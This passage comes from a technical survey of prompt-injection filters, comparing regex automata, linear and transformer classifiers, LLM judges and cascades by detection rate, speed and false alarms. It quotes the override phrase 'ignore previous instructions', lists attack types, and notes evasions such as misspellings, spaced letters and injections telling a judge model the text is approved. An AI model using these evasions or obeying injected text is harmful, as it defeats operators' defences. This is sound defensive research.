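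Another technique looks for a change of writing style within a document, since an indirect injection has a different author from the text around it. It found every attack in an artificial test set whose injections included commands in capitals, but none in a later set whose injections matched the tone of the document. The third technique adds up near misses from the same sender and becomes stricter after several, so it can respond to repeated probing even when no single message matches.

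Munirathinam has not yet implemented the other three. They would look for sudden changes in how predictable the text is, track which parts of a tool call come from untrusted sources, and weight each detector's vote by its past accuracy.

### Rules in other languages

Published rule lists are mostly in English, and so are most of the texts researchers use to test them. The CASCADE test set is mostly English, with just over a hundred tool descriptions in Turkish, so its results are weak evidence about attacks in other languages.

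In Maiorano's study of the programming tutor, far more attacks in Brazilian Portuguese than in English got through, although the rule list included some Portuguese patterns. This result is for the whole defence, because Maiorano did not report the regex layer separately by language.

| Type of attack | English attacks missed | Portuguese attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a new role | 0% | 100% |
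| Overriding instructions | 0% | 55.6% |
| Using an unusual output format | 0% | 43.3% |
| Escalating over several turns | 52.0% | 100% |
| Extracting the system prompt | 52.9% | 100% |
| Encoded or disguised text | 60.0% | 41.7% |
| All types | 25.1% | 73.5% |

Maiorano found that 34% of the Portuguese attack patterns had no corresponding regex. Accented letters contributed to 12% of the Portuguese attacks that got through, and normalisation might have caught some of those. Catching the rest would require more rules, preferably written by native speakers, because literal translations miss natural phrasing and many languages have more verb endings than English.

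Combining lists of fixed phrases at most adds their state counts together, so lists of similar size in ten languages would need at most about ten times as much memory as one. Writing and testing the ten lists is the larger burden. An operator could instead translate every prompt into English and keep a single list, but translation would require a trained model and take far longer than the scan.

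## Automata compared with trained classifiers, and the two combined

A trained classifier computes a score from features of a text, and the filter reacts when the score passes a threshold. Training sets the weight of each feature from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, so a sentence can score highly even if nobody has listed it as forbidden.

Three kinds of classifier differ greatly in size and speed. A linear classifier adds up one weight per feature. A transformer classifier runs the text through the type of neural network used in language models, often with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. A language model used as a judge takes the text and a question about it, then generates a verdict.

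### A linear classifier built from fragments

*The Mirror Design Pattern* compares a linear classifier called a support vector machine with a baseline of regexes, which found only 14.1% of attacks. The classifier's features are up to 15,000 fragments of three to five characters. It starts with a constant, adds the weight of every fragment that occurs in the text, and flags the text if the total is above zero.

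The word "ignore", with a space on each side, contains 15 such fragments. The misspelling "ignroe" keeps three of them. A literal rule for "ignore" doesn't match the misspelling, whereas the classifier gives the text a lower score but may still flag it because of its other words. Spaced-out letters are harder for the classifier because its fragments don't cross word boundaries, so "i g n o r e" yields only single letters between spaces.

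An Aho–Corasick automaton could find all 15,000 fragments in one pass, with at most 75,001 states if every character takes one byte. The program would add each fragment's weight the first time that fragment appeared. This kind of linear classifier therefore resembles a list of very short literals, each with a point score. The OWASP Core Rule Set uses similar scoring, but training sets the classifier's points.

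The choice of training texts strongly affects those points. Early versions gave high weights to pieces of "secret" and "password", which indicate a topic rather than an attack. The final training set has 5,000 texts in four languages. It matches attacks with harmless texts of similar language, format and length, so that the classifier can't use those features to tell them apart.

### Detecting new wordings

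The final test set contained 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts. The linear classifier detected 238 of the attacks (96%) and flagged 31 harmless texts (11%). Prompt Guard 2, a transformer classifier from Meta with 22 million parameters, detected 110 attacks (44%) and flagged 14 harmless texts (5%).

The linear classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of curated public data as the test set, while Prompt Guard 2 had no extra training. On heavily paraphrased attacks, each detected only about 21%. The comparison with the regexes is also inexact, because the 99.2% reported as their share of correct matches must come from a different set of texts. Detecting 14.1% of 248 attacks means 35 correct matches, and a single false alarm would reduce that share to 97.2%.

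*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on injections that tell an agent to wait for a later event before acting. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless documents, three published detectors caught 13%, 41% and 53% of these attacks. After retraining on similar examples, they caught 88% to 99%.

The same generator produced the training and test attacks by combining 32 sentence templates with lists of conditions, triggers and malicious tasks. A DFA with one rule per template, and gaps for the variable parts, would probably also detect most of them. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch attacks people write without the generator. Attackers who adapt their wording can defeat trained classifiers too, and Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that their detector is not hardened against such attackers.

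In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained nokast-secureRAG, a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters, as a filter. It reads a user's question together with a retrieved document and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. Rai tested it on 659 synthetic examples.

| Filter | Kind | Attacks detected | Harmless texts flagged |
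|---|---|---|---|
| Regexes | Patterns | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa | Transformer | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | Transformer | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Language model | 43.7% | 45.9% |
| nokast-secureRAG | Language model | 99.4% | 2.6% |

The regexes did better than Llama Guard on both measures, so a trained model isn't necessarily the better filter. Llama Guard is trained to detect unsafe content in general, not injections in particular. Rai's own model had an advantage because its training examples came from the same generator as the test examples.

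A second test used 120 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair contain the same sentence, which is harmless in one and hostile in the other. For example, "Delete all previous output" is normal in a disk utility manual but suspicious in a news article. A DFA rule that matches only that sentence gives the same answer for both. Rai's model labelled both documents correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for DeBERTa and 17.5% for the regexes.

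The user's question contributed less to detection than the design might suggest. When Rai removed the question from the main test, the model still detected 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless texts. Most of the evidence was in the retrieved document, which any of the other filters could also read.

The same model found only 2 of 300 documents from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark whose attacks insert false facts instead of instructions. The regexes found none. Before its special training, the model had found 14.3%, so training for one kind of attack made it worse at detecting another.

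### False positives in quotations and long documents

Quoted attacks are difficult for classifiers as well as for patterns. *The Mirror Design Pattern* tested classifiers on 2,386 harmless security documents, such as reports that discuss attack phrases. The linear classifier flagged 51.9% of them and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Raising the linear classifier's threshold cut this to 12.3%, but a higher threshold also lets more attacks through. A DFA has no threshold, so an operator has to change a rule or what the filter does when the rule matches.

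Long documents create another problem, which Szczepaniak and colleagues measured with a detector called DeFuse. DeFuse uses FastText to turn words into lists of numbers and applies a linear classifier to them. To find an injection inside a longer text, it scores overlapping windows of 15 words and flags the document if any window scores too high.

If each window has a probability p of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a document with N windows is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per window would have to be about 0.013%.

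Overlapping windows aren't fully independent, but the effect was just as clear in practice. Using the same threshold for all lengths, DeFuse flagged 6.4% of harmless texts at 20 words, 85.6% at 500 words and 100% at 2,000 words. Operators can avoid this by setting a different threshold for each range of lengths.

Rule lists have the same weakness, because a longer text gives them more chances to match. If a forbidden phrase appears on one harmless page in a thousand, a 100-page document has about a 10% chance of containing it. An operator who tests rules only on short chat messages will underestimate how often they match harmless text in long retrieved reports.

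### Whether speed still separates them

A 500-word text has about 3,000 characters, so at three nanoseconds per look-up, a DFA scans it in about 0.01 milliseconds. The times below for trained filters come from different machines and texts, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Filter | Kind | Time per text | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | Automaton | About 0.01 ms | 500 words, calculated |
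| Mirror | Linear | 0.13 ms (median) | Its 524 test texts |
| DeFuse | Linear | 2.89 ms (mean) | 500 words, on a laptop |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Transformer | 31 ms | Mostly short texts, on a laptop |
| PIGuard | Transformer | 43 ms | Mostly short texts, on a laptop |
| nokast-secureRAG | Language model | 404 ms (median) | One request at a time |

The DFA is about 300 times as fast as DeFuse, but a user waiting for a language model won't notice the three milliseconds DeFuse takes. The difference matters mainly to services with a lot of traffic, because one processor core could check about 350 texts of this length per second with DeFuse and more than 100,000 with a DFA. For most applications, speed is no longer a good reason to choose an automaton over a linear classifier.

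Automata are still faster than transformers and language models, although processing many texts together narrows the gap. In batches of 32, Rai's model took 37 milliseconds per text. Batching lets a server process more texts, but a single user still waited 404 milliseconds, most of which the model spent writing about 36 words of reasoning before the label. Faster software for running the model reduced the wait to 293 milliseconds.

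A newer type of model, the decision model, takes a question with a list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each, without writing out its reasoning. Goldstuck, in *Decision engines are the next big hype*, reports that Cloudflare measured about 39 milliseconds for its own model, Clef-flash, and 524 for Jev, the competing product that started the trend in September 2026. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, so checking a million prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost $42.

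### Memory, repeatability, explanations and updates

The other criteria depend more on how each type of filter works than on test results.

| Criterion | DFA | Linear classifier | Transformer classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Kilobytes to many gigabytes, depending on the rules | Probably under 1 MB for Mirror's 15,000 fragments | 88 MB for 22 million parameters at four bytes each | About 1 GB for Rai's model |
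| Same text, same result? | Yes, with the same table | Yes, apart from possible rounding differences | Usually, though rounding can vary with hardware and batch size | Not always, especially if the model chooses words at random |
| Explanation | The rule and where it matched | The features that added most to the score | Usually only a score | A written reason, which may not be the real one |
| Update | Add a rule and recompile | Label examples and retrain | Label examples and retrain | Rewrite the question or retrain |

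A DFA can need far more memory than a linear classifier. By the earlier estimate, OpenRouter's 33 injection rules could take 170 MB as a single DFA. A linear classifier avoids state explosion because each new feature adds only one weight.

The DFA gives a much more useful explanation than a trained classifier does. When the rule forget_instructions matches, the operator can see which words triggered it and which pattern to change. A linear classifier can list the fragments that raised the score, but several dozen pieces such as "gnor" don't explain the decision. DeFuse can identify the 15-word window with the highest score, but that window is too wide for redacting an access key.

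Using a language model as the judge adds a risk, because it can follow instructions in the text it checks. An injection can address the judge directly, for example by claiming that somebody has already approved the document. *The Mirror Design Pattern* gives this as a reason to keep such models out of the first layer. A DFA or linear classifier doesn't interpret instructions, although an attacker can still choose words that avoid a match or lower the score.

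Adding a rule to a DFA doesn't change what the other rules match, even though the compiler rebuilds the table. Retraining a classifier can change how it labels any text, so the operator has to repeat all the tests. Training can be quick (Rai's took 14.6 minutes), but preparing the examples takes more work. One large model wrote 5,233 of Rai's examples, and another checked every label.

Overlap between training and test data can also make results look better than they are. In an early version of the Mirror experiments, 18.6% of the test data had leaked into one of the training sets, so the classifier could do well on those texts by remembering them. A rule list can have a similar problem if its author writes the rules after reading the test set.

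Decision models may be easier to update. Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* points out that a new detector can begin as a question in plain language, without new training. The operator still has to test how well each question works. In the company's test on 1,985 synthetic emails, every open model that Abnormal ran itself found only a small fraction of the attacks when 99% of its alarms had to be correct. The test covered phishing and other email attacks, not prompt injection.

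### The expected cost of a cascade

A cascade runs a cheap filter on every input and passes only some inputs to a more expensive one. If the first filter takes time c₁, the second takes c₂, and a share q of inputs goes on to the second, the average time per input is:

c₁ + q × c₂

Suppose the first filter takes time c₁ per input, the second takes c₂, and a fraction q of inputs reach the second. The cascade is then faster on average than the second filter alone if c₁ is less than (1 − q) × c₂, the average time per input saved by stopping early.

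*The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a cascade that protects AI agents in web browsers. The first stage looks for text that a page hides from the user, such as text that is almost transparent or off the screen. This stage doesn't use a DFA, but the calculation of processing time is the same as for one that does. The check takes an average of 0.06 milliseconds, and the second stage, a language model on a server, takes 288 milliseconds.

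The first stage stopped 89 of 678 attacks, or 13.1%, so q is 0.869. The average time is then 0.06 + 0.869 × 288, or about 250 milliseconds. The first stage saves about 38 milliseconds per attack.

This average covers only the attacks. The test also included 322 harmless tasks. If they all went on to the language model, the average for the full set would be about 262 milliseconds. The first stage would then save 8.9% of the calls to the server, instead of the 13.1% that Lan and Kaul report. If only 1% of traffic were attacks, the first stage would save only about 0.3 milliseconds per input.

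Lan and Kaul also claim that the first stage is about 17,000 times as fast as the second. Their two averages, 288 and 0.06 milliseconds, give a factor of 4,800. The abstract gives 0.02 milliseconds for the first stage, which would make the factor 14,400. The exact factor hardly affects the average time for an attack, which would be about 250 milliseconds even if the first stage took no time, because 86.9% of attacks go on to the language model.

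The first stage also stopped only 89 of the 240 hidden-text attacks it was designed to catch. A final stage, which applies fixed rules to the agent's network requests, stopped 259 attacks. Without that stage, 39.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.88% for the full system. The fixed rules were therefore more useful for checking actions than for saving time at the start.

Running a DFA before a classifier usually saves time, but not much. For a 500-word text, the DFA takes about 0.01 milliseconds and DeFuse takes 2.89, so the DFA only has to stop about 0.3% of texts to save time. But as with early exit between strata, few prompts in ordinary traffic stop early, so q, the fraction of texts that still go to the classifier, is close to 1.

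Combining two filters saves a lot of time only if the first can clear harmless texts without running the second. A rule list is poorly suited to this because a text that matches no rule may still be an attack. A sensitive linear classifier is a better candidate. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks and Prompt Guard 2 checks only the texts that Mirror's classifier flags. At the error rates from the test, it would check about 12% of texts, and the average time per text would fall from 109 milliseconds with Prompt Guard 2 alone to about 13.5.

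But such a cascade detects an attack only if both filters do. On the Mirror test set, it could detect at most the 44% of attacks that Prompt Guard 2 found, although the linear classifier alone found 96%. It would raise fewer false alarms than either filter alone and save time, but it would miss more than half of the attacks that the linear classifier catches. The cascade is of little use unless the second filter is good at recognising the attacks that reach it.

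Some systems combine filters without trying to save time. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* describes a defence that runs patterns and a small transformer classifier on every user message. Unlike ElephantBroker's scanner, it runs the classifier even on messages that the patterns would already block, so q is 1. Each filter can catch attacks the other misses. The whole defence, which also checks retrieved documents and the model's reply, adds a median of 61.2 milliseconds.

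### Blocking, replacing and flagging

Like OpenRouter, the chatbot defence can flag, redact or block text. It chooses among these actions based on the confidence score of the pattern match.

When the first filter blocks a message by mistake, no later filter can correct the error. Suppose a rule list blocks 6,000 of 100,000 harmless prompts, about the same rate as CASCADE's rule engine. A more accurate classifier placed after it couldn't reduce that number and might add false alarms of its own.

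A false match does far less harm if it only sends the prompt to a classifier. A classifier that flags 5% of harmless texts would block 300 of those 6,000 prompts if the two filters' mistakes were independent. The number would probably be higher, because a security report that quotes an attack can trigger both filters. It can't exceed 5,000, the number of harmless prompts the classifier would flag if it checked all of them. The prompts that the classifier clears reach the model a few dozen milliseconds late.

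However, the filter now blocks an attack only if both checks detect it. To avoid this, an operator can run the classifier on every prompt and use a lower threshold for prompts that match a rule. The match then counts as evidence but doesn't decide the result alone. This loses the time a cascade would save, and the operator has to measure how many extra false alarms the lower threshold causes.

Replacing the matched words with a placeholder is less severe than blocking the message, but it can change the meaning of a harmless one. If someone asks what "ignore previous instructions" means in a security report, the model may receive a question about the placeholder instead. The user then gets a confusing answer and may not know that a filter caused it.

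The chatbot defence can refer flagged messages to a person after the model has replied. At a 6% false-alarm rate, people could have to review 6,000 of every 100,000 harmless prompts. If the model controls an agent that can send emails or delete files, the review may also come too late.

The harm a mistake would do should determine which matches block. Abnormal's system removes an email from the inbox when it detects an attack, so a false alarm can hide an important message from a customer. The company therefore compares models by how many attacks they find when 99% of their alarms are correct. The chatbot defence uses two thresholds for its classifier, and it likewise sets the blocking threshold so that as large a share of blocks as possible is correct.

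A DFA produces no score, so the operator decides for each rule what to do when it matches. The operator can redact text that matches a distinctive access key format, block a prompt that contains a known control token, and only flag one that contains "root access". The flagged prompts can also help improve the classifier. In the chatbot defence, the operator retrains the model each month and adds the prompts that reviewers confirmed as false alarms to the training data as harmless examples.
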